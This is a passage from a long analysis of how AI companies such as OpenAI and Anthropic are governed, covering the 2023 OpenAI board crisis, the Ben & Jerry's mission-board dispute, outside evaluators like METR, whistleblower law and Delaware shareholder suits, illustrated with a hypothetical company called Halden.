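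On Monday, November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Field reports that more than 750 eventually signed, about 97% of the staff. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman three days earlier, also signed and publicly expressed regret.

By Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft had no vote on the new directors, but Nadella and Altman discussed candidates in texts shown to jurors in the Musk trial, according to Courthouse News. Altman returned to the board the following March.

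### Why a valid legal power failed

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Microsoft and the staff had no legal power to reverse the removal, but they succeeded because they could leave the board with almost no employees.

Microsoft's job offer to the staff was probably the most important pressure on the directors. People who threaten to resign normally have to find new jobs, and they may not be able to continue the same work. Microsoft could give the staff jobs and let them continue their work, because it had money, computers and access to the technology that the partnership produced. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us," according to California Insider. If the staff had moved, Altman would have built the same systems at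 a company with no nonprofit above it, so keeping to the directors' decision could have made things worse even by their own standards.

The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's investors, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million earlier that year could expect about $3 million, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if OpenAI collapsed.

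That doesn't show most people signed for the money. Many admired Altman, and some may have signed because everyone around them had. According to evidence unsealed for the trial, Sutskever held vested shares worth about $4 billion. He still voted to fire Altman, and testified that he hadn't worried about losing the shares.

Microsoft's money helped reverse Altman's firing, but it could not have done so if most of the staff had supported the board. The board gave them little reason to, because it had accused Altman of dishonesty without describing a single lie. The law professor Stavros Gadinis's summary in Fortune, "The capital won," is therefore only partly right.

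Murati could have helped explain the dismissal, since her complaints were part of the reason for it. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to make its decision look legitimate before she would agree to stay on, while the directors were relying on her support to make it look legitimate. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." But the directors made a mistake by appointing her without making sure that she would defend them.

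The directors kept the plan secret because Sutskever feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." The fear was sensible because Altman was a popular chief executive, but secrecy also prevented the directors from testing their evidence or preparing anyone for the news. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale also criticized the short timetable and the lack of a full inquiry. Altman, who called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" at the trial, said the board had offered him little justification, according to Quartz (2026).

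### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's gave its independent directors much narrower powers, but its buyer, Unilever, had agreed to those powers in a contract. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the two agreed to an 11-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, and independent directors filled the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors and could be removed only if a majority of them requested it.

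This board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered harmful to the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed the rest of the staff.

The arrangement lasted about twenty years without an open fight, and sometimes it worked. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in Israeli-occupied territory and would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel.

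The directors wanted the announcement to leave out any promise to stay in Israel, but the Unilever-appointed chief executive included one. Fried and Reiter explain that the announced plan also conflicted with Israeli law, which prohibits a company from serving most of the country while refusing to sell in the settlements. Ending sales in the settlements therefore meant ending them in Israel too.

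At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled with him by permanently transferring to him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory under Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued Unilever the next month. A judge refused to block the transfer, and the two sides settled in December.

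Under the settlement, Unilever agreed to provide $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's approval. Unilever then rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had censored their statements and withheld payments.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which forced out Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that only two of eight directors remained, both linked to the owners.

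In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of another (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He ruled that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, reasoning that the contract had "outlined exhaustively" the board's powers and that suing was not among them (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The contract made the directors responsible for protecting the mission but did not clearly give them a way to enforce it. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments.

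### Can mission guardians make things worse?

Fried and Reiter call directors like these "self-appointed mission guardians," because they choose their own successors and can override investors. The usual worry is that such people will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much, harming investors while achieving the opposite of what they wanted. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk." (Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

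The evidence that investors suffered is weaker than it first appears. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, many times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. But it also released disappointing results that month, so it is unclear how much of the fall the boycott caused. For a few days, OpenAI's investors were in real danger of losing everything, but Altman returned and the share sale went ahead within months.

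The argument that the Ben & Jerry's directors damaged their own mission is strong. Zinger's license to sell the ice cream in Israel would have expired at the end of 2022, and now he can sell it there indefinitely.

The argument is weaker for OpenAI. Fried and Reiter point out that Altman stayed while safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. But Altman would also have stayed if the board had done nothing. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new vision that suited a new company, and Murati described her complaints as "completely management related." WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. The clearest harm to the mission was the loss of three directors who had been willing to challenge Altman.

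Fried and Reiter prefer a "kill switch" like Anthropic's failsafe, which lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They wrote before Anthropic disclosed the failsafe's 85% threshold. They accept that a kill switch makes guardians less able to protect the public.

The opposite view is that these directors had too little power. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accuses Unilever and Magnum of dismantling the safeguards they had inherited. According to Asian Trader, a judge in a separate shareholder lawsuit found Unilever had "ultimate control" over whether to carry out the boycott.

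This explanation fits the facts better. In both cases, the directors announced a decision that only other people could carry out, and those people followed someone else. A kill switch would have spared Unilever some trouble, but it would not have fixed that problem. Fried and Reiter are still right that a broad mission gives directors room to choose badly. A mission of "safe AI" is at least as open to interpretation as that of a "progressive, nonpartisan" ice cream company.

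### Evidence from larger samples

Two dramatic failures can't show how outside directors usually behave. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, 2013) examined the minutes of more ordinary board meetings, at 11 companies partly owned by the Israeli government. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5% of issues and asked for more information on 8%. On 99% of issues, they heard only one option. The sample is small and unusual, but the results suggest that most boards seldom oppose the chief executive.

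Independent directors seem to be valuable to shareholders. Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen (2010), in *The Value of Independent Directors*, found that when such directors died suddenly, their companies' share prices fell by 0.85% on average, or $85 million for a company worth $10 billion. Sudden deaths make a good test because companies don't choose when they happen. The fall was smaller for directors who had joined during the current chief executive's tenure, which suggests that formal independence isn't enough.

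In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied companies that US rules forced to add outsiders to their boards in the early 2000s. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they couldn't. AI companies are probably hard for outsiders to learn about, since insiders run most of the tests and understand them best.

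Germany offers a test of directors who already know the company, because workers there elect a third of the supervisory board at many medium-sized companies and half at the largest. In August 1994 the country dropped the one-third requirement for new smaller stock corporations but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies formed just before and just after the change. It found no effect on wages, while investment in buildings and equipment, if anything, rose where workers had seats.

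Contrary to critics' fears, worker directors didn't scare off investment, but they didn't visibly win much for workers either. With a third of the votes, they can argue and learn things but can't outvote the other directors. In *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that companies where workers held half the seats traded at a 31% discount to those where they held a third. That comparison is less reliable, because the rule giving workers half the seats applies to larger companies, which differ in other ways.

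Neither study measured safety. Volkswagen is a discouraging example, since it cheated on diesel emissions tests while workers' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board. Those workers depended on the company selling cars.

Foundations that control companies can use their power to change the board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In October 2025 it fell out with the company's board over how quickly to replace directors. The chair and six other independent directors stepped down, and the foundation's chair took over as chair of the company. No rival offered to hire the entire workforce, and the company kept running.

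However, the foundation was pushing for a stronger response because Novo Nordisk was losing ground commercially to the American drug company Eli Lilly. Fried and Reiter argue that foundations like this one mostly want what investors want. The case therefore shows that a foundation can replace a board to get better business results, but it is much weaker evidence that one could do so to delay a profitable product.

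Investors can lose money when public concerns prevail, as they did at the chocolate maker Hershey. A charitable trust that supports a school controls the company, and in 2002 it announced plans to sell its controlling stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees abandoned the sale. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that the announcement raised the share price by more than 25%, after allowing for market movements, and that the cancellation cut it by nearly 12%. They put shareholders' loss at roughly $2.7 billion, which doesn't include whatever the town gained from keeping the company under local control.

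Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark performed better when the foundation was more separate from the company's managers. This is a correlation and concerns profits, but it counts against filling a foundation's board with the company's own directors, as OpenAI did in 2025.

### What a director needs besides a vote

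Suppose Halden's outside directors learn that the chief executive has hidden a failed safety test, and they have the votes to fire him. They will need evidence that doesn't come entirely from his colleagues. OpenAI's directors relied heavily on two executives who both later signed the letter against them. Halden's bylaws could give its outside directors a budget to hire lawyers and technical experts who report only to them. The directors should also have an explicit right to go to court in the company's name, and money set aside for it, to avoid the gap that Ben & Jerry's directors discovered.

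The directors also need a replacement chief executive who has agreed in advance to take the job and defend the decision. Finding one is difficult because each person they approach might warn the current chief executive. The board could reduce that risk by choosing an emergency successor every year, before it suspects any wrongdoing.

A plan for dealing with Halden's largest investor matters just as much. California strongly protects people's right to change jobs, so courts might not enforce a promise by the investor not to hire Halden's staff. Halden has more freedom over its technology, and could refuse to license its models on terms that would let an investor continue the same work without Halden.

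Directors should have the public explanation ready before the dismissal. Outside lawyers can check it for defamation and remove details that would help attackers. Employees can evaluate a specific statement, such as "He told us that the safety committee had approved three changes when it had approved one", much more easily than a claim that someone wasn't candid. Gadinis proposes that AI companies write down how they make safety decisions, name the officers responsible and report audit results to an independent board committee. With such records, Halden's directors could point to the rule that the chief executive had broken instead of asking the staff to trust them.

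Finally, employees shouldn't lose a lot of money because a director did the right thing. Suppose Halden's staff are about to sell 10 million shares at $100 each, and the dismissal would cut the price to $70. Halden could promise in advance to make up the difference if a board decision on safety grounds disrupts a planned sale. That would cost $300 million, which Halden would have to set aside early because it might struggle to raise money during a crisis. That is a lot for a safeguard Halden may never use, but losing nearly all of its researchers in a weekend would probably cost more.

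## How outsiders learn what insiders are doing

Halden's directors can fire a chief executive who hid a failed safety test only if somebody tells them about the test. People with less power than directors depend even more on being told. A shareholder won't know to vote against a lease listed in the accounts as ordinary rent, and nobody will know to sue over a finding that an executive deleted. xAI dropped its public benefit status more than a year before the public heard about it, so outsiders had no chance to object.

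The chance of discovery also determines how large a penalty has to be to deter insiders. Halden's chief executive gains a net $45 million a year from the overpriced lease. Suppose discovery means giving up the gain and paying a penalty. If the chance of discovery is q, the scheme stops being worthwhile when q × penalty exceeds (1 − q) × $45 million. At a 50% chance, any penalty above $45 million is enough. At 5%, the penalty has to exceed $855 million, which few executives could pay.

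### What investors can ask for

At a private company, a typical investors' rights agreement gives larger investors audited accounts each year, unaudited accounts each quarter, next year's budget and a right to question the managers. The company can usually withhold trade secrets and legal advice, and can refuse to share information with an investor it considers a competitor. Investors must keep what they learn confidential, and these information rights normally end when the company goes public.

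None of this would expose the breaches at Halden. The accounts show what the data center costs but not who owns it, and they contain nothing about pathogens. An investor could bargain for more, such as the results of every dangerous-capability test within ten days, but some investors don't even insist on audited accounts. Theranos, a blood-testing company whose technology didn't work, raised more than $700 million, much of it from people who never saw any.

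The public sees even less. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI's nonprofit has to file public documents with the tax authorities every year, while Anthropic, as a for-profit company, doesn't. Anthropic's early charters became easy to find only because Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, obtained copies from the state of Delaware and shared them online. Tax filings can be revealing, but they arrive late. OpenAI's nonprofit dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its filing for 2024, which it didn't submit until near the end of 2025.

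### Inspecting the company's records

Any shareholder of a Delaware company, even one with a single share, can demand to inspect its records under section 220 of the state's corporation law. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, so this right is now cheap to acquire there. The shareholder needs a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement, and some credible evidence for the suspicion. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can sue, but a lawsuit often takes months.

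Shareholders can use their right to inspect company records to uncover serious failures of safety oversight. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders used this right to obtain hundreds of thousands of pages of internal records. They learned that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't regularly set aside time to discuss the subject.

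In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let an investor in Palantir, then a private company, see emails as well, because the company had done the relevant business informally. Companies complained that lawyers used such demands to look for grounds to sue, and in March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the law. Shareholders now get a fixed set of mostly formal records, including board minutes, papers that went to the board and recent annual accounts. To see anything else, they generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is essential.

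This change does the most harm when insiders conceal something. Board papers would show that Halden's directors read an accurate memo about the trillion-dollar gamble, but they wouldn't contain the pathogen finding, because the executive cut it before the report reached the board. The original draft is probably in somebody's email, but to get it, a shareholder would need strong evidence that it exists.

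The new 2025 list did help shareholders by including contracts under section 122(18), the provision that lets a company promise someone a veto. A founder can no longer easily hide such a contract from other shareholders.

### The public benefit report

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on its public goals, how it measures progress toward them and how well it has done. The company can choose its own measures, and the law doesn't require it to publish the statement or have it audited. Some other states require benefit corporations to publish a report every year, but *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (J. Haskell Murray, 2015) found that fewer than a tenth of the companies in its sample had done so.

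Anthropic goes beyond what Delaware law requires by making its report annual and public. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company assesses itself against five goals. The first is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the others concern industry-wide safe practice, democracy, prosperity and the sharing of AI's benefits. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei offers evidence such as the more than 33,000 serious software flaws that cyberdefenders found with Claude.

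The report is a poor place to look for a breach because its goals are so broad. Anthropic can't reach most of them alone, as Amodei acknowledges, so missing one wouldn't show that the company had broken a promise. Someone checking whether Halden gave its testers eight weeks needs to know when testing began and when the model came out. Anthropic's separate risk reports, which cover dangerous capabilities and safeguards, are more useful for this kind of check. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages, compared with three for the Public Benefit Report's section on technical safety.

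### What listing brought into the open

Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft of its share registration on June 1. It filed the public version on October 26, which was 24 days before trading began. According to Rijo, the 33 exhibits to the public version include the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and the contracts under which Google, Amazon and Broadcom finance the company.

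Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. SEC rules let a company do this without prior approval if it keeps the information confidential and considers it immaterial, but SEC staff can ask the company to justify the redactions.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that might not happen, courts consider how likely it is and how large its effect would be, mainly on the company. Suppose Halden's tests show an extra 1% chance of the disaster in the earlier example, which would cost shareholders $50 billion and everyone else $450 billion. That adds $500 million to shareholders' expected losses and $4.5 billion to the public's. Since Halden is worth $100 billion, its lawyers could argue that the test results aren't material because the added expected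 loss to shareholders is only 0.5% of the company's value.

A listed company can keep even material facts secret for a while, because US law imposes no general duty to reveal them all immediately. Besides its quarterly and annual reports, it has to publish notices of certain events, such as a serious cyberattack, within four business days, but a failed safety test isn't one of those events. If the company does discuss a subject, it must not mislead investors by leaving out important facts.

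One of these notices could help the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company has to describe the disagreement publicly. A director who lost a vote on a dangerous release could alert the public within a week by resigning over it. OpenAI is still private, so it has no such duty.

Share filings are still written to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so outsiders have good reason to want information from someone who isn't selling anything. Mowshowitz, for example, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in its filing, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

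### Evaluators inside the company

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team has six members, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic gave them company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions.

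Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to experts who can tell the public what it means. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate the company, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. A delay could do more harm than a redaction if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

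Auditors are more honest when the company they audit doesn't choose or pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, an experiment with factories in India that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The randomly assigned auditors were more truthful, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

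METR meets part of this standard. It took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. But Anthropic chose METR and controls its access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to be there. Even so, David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision in 2009, found its examiners too deferential to the banks.

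### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR had already caught errors as an outsider. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR agreed only because of evidence from elsewhere and considered the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no."

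The next investigation went much deeper. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to use the models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

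METR published two documents on November 5. One was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition of that report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

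According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read. Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

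Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the doubt, which readers needed to know about to judge how close the company was to its threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could notice the omission, and neither a shareholder vote nor a quarterly report would have revealed it.

The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The benchmark data gave 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

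Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

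This is a serious limitation because experts don't yet agree on how to measure the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argued that there are no settled methods for testing whether an AI system might undermine human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence and not just an evaluator's verdict. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is also reasonable, since publishing ways to build AI faster could worsen a dangerous race, but it doesn't justify hiding the evidence from the government. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers read the full assessment without giving it to other laboratories.

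Five days after METR's publication, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's findings may not have caused the disclosure, but investors had both before they could buy shares.

The warning was still late, because METR's review covered models from July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, those weeks brought as much progress as thirty-two weeks used to. Insiders can also discover problems late. A blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had only recently found an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests.

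### Employees who speak up

Employees can warn outsiders sooner than an evaluator who visits for eleven weeks. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed more of them than auditors or the SEC did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of coming forward.

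OpenAI used its employees' shares to discourage them from talking after they left. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to take back shares, though Piper found his signature on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI then dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

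US securities law gives whistleblowers some protection even at private companies. An SEC rule bans agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to the regulator, and in 2023 the SEC fined the private energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 for breaking it. Federal law also forbids retaliation against someone who reports a possible securities violation to the SEC. An employee of a private company who tells only a manager has weaker protection, because the main federal statute covering internal reports applies mostly to listed companies. Anthropic's employees gained that protection when the company listed, but OpenAI's employees do not have it yet.

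These rules mainly concern lies to investors. If Halden's investors read the accurate memo about the trillion-dollar gamble, an employee who went to the SEC would probably have no securities violation to report. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies similarly argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated.

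California addressed part of this problem in SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026 and also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The law protects employees who report activities at their company that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees can also report breaches of SB 53. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

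Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give employees who file reports monthly updates, and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to pass a report to an officer or director it accuses. A member of Halden's safety team could therefore get the pathogen finding to the board without going through the executive who cut it.

SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant or outside contractor who came across the finding would have to rely on more general laws. A quarter is also a long time to wait when Halden plans to release the model in two weeks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide.

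### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

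The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has good reason to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them as easily as anyone else. But if Korbak's account is correct, OpenAI punished people for giving an evaluator information that evaluators need. Either way, employees who don't know exactly what they may share will tend to share less.

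SB 53 might not protect researchers who talk to an outside evaluator, even if everything they say is true, because the law doesn't include outside evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report. OpenAI could fix this in its contracts with METR and the other assessors by listing the kinds of information that employees may give them and promising not to punish anyone for an honest mistake about what the list covers.

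### Getting information to people who can act

| Channel | Who receives the information | Independence from insiders | Speed | Depth on safety | What the recipient can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investor contracts | Larger investors | Low | Quarterly | Low | Vote, and sometimes veto |
| Section 220 | A shareholder who asks | Medium, since a court can order disclosure | Months | Medium, if the board discussed the issue | Use it in a lawsuit |
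| PBC report | Shareholders, and the public at Anthropic | Low | Every one or two years | Low | Protest |
| Securities filings | Everyone | Medium, since lying is illegal | Days to months | Low to medium | Sell shares or sue |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators, then the public with redactions | Fairly high, but the company controls access | Weeks to months | High | Publish |
| Reports under SB 53 | Managers, directors or government | High | Possibly the same day | High, but from one person's view | Directors can stop a release; the state can investigate |

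Embedded evaluators such as METR's probably learn the most, but they can't delay a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but knows much less about the models. The trust can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it hadn't done so for the August edition, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Even governments may get an incomplete picture. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI disclosed only some of its safety incidents.

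Anthropic could fix much of this by having METR send its unredacted findings to the trustees whenever it sends them to management. The trustees could promise to keep the findings confidential, so sharing them wouldn't help competitors. OpenAI could do the same with the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. Paul Christiano, as a Foundation director, would be an especially useful reader, since METR grew out of a research center he founded.

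## When shareholders can sue

A shareholder who learns about Halden's overpriced lease can sue the chief executive without winning a vote or sitting on the board. Delaware courts classify shareholder suits as direct or derivative based on who suffered the harm and who would receive the money. In a direct suit, shareholders sue over a wrong to themselves, such as a misleading document that persuaded them to approve a merger, and they keep what they win. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any recovery goes to the company. A suit over the lease would be derivative because Halden paid the excess rent.

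### The stages of a derivative suit

A shareholder can bring a derivative suit with just one share, since Delaware's general rule sets no minimum holding, as Open Casebook notes. But the shareholder must have owned stock when the misconduct happened and must keep it until the case ends. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at the November 2026 listing therefore can't bring a derivative suit over what its directors did before then. If another company buys Halden, shareholders who lose their stock in the deal usually can't continue a derivative suit.

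The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder can demand that the board sue, but directors usually refuse and courts usually accept the refusal. Most plaintiffs instead try to convince a judge that a demand would be pointless. The judge considers the directors one at a time. A director can't fairly assess the claim if they gained a significant personal benefit from the misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of personal liability, or depend on someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. If at least half the board fails this test, the suit can go ahead.

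This makes a company with an independent board harder to sue. With all seven of Anthropic's board seats filled, a shareholder would have to disqualify four directors. Shareholders elect only three, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have chosen at least one of the four.

The plaintiff must support this argument with specific facts before getting any right to question witnesses. Many plaintiffs look for those facts by inspecting company records under section 220. Even if the judge lets the case proceed, the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate, and the committee can ask the court to end the suit.

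What the plaintiff must then prove depends on the misconduct. Halden's chief executive was on both sides of the lease and would have to show that its terms were fair. Most Delaware charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a plaintiff suing the directors will probably get nothing without proving disloyalty or bad faith. A court that finds against the chief executive can cancel the lease and order repayment to Halden, though most cases that get this far settle.

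### Why anyone with a small stake sues

Suppose Halden has overpaid by $100 million, and a suit to recover it would cost $5 million and have a 50% chance of success. A shareholder who pays the lawyers herself gains from suing only if her share of the expected $50 million recovery exceeds $5 million, so she would need to own more than 10% of Halden. A shareholder with 0.001% would spend $5 million for an expected benefit of $500.

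Lawyers solve this problem by working for a share of the recovery. If the court would award them 20%, they can expect $10 million for $5 million of work, and the shareholder pays nothing. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged Elon Musk's 2018 pay package, valued at up to about $56 billion. A Delaware judge canceled the package in 2024. The state's supreme court restored it in December 2025 but still awarded Tornetta's lawyers about $54 million.

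A suit to delay a profitable launch recovers no money for lawyers to share. Courts can award legal fees for improvements that bring in no money, but only if the company or its shareholders benefit. Lawyers therefore have a good reason to challenge Halden's lease but very little reason to challenge its trillion-dollar gamble, because the gamble makes shareholders richer on average.

### Oversight claims, from Caremark to Boeing

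Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to watch over the company. This is called a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over charges that it rewarded doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Honest incompetence isn't enough, so the plaintiff must show that directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or had one and deliberately ignored the problems it revealed.

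For two decades, shareholders rarely got far with these claims. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's managers had received repeated warnings about listeria bacteria, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The directors argued that the company had followed government food safety rules. The court replied that managers could follow those rules without the board monitoring the most important risk to the business. The case later settled for $60 million.

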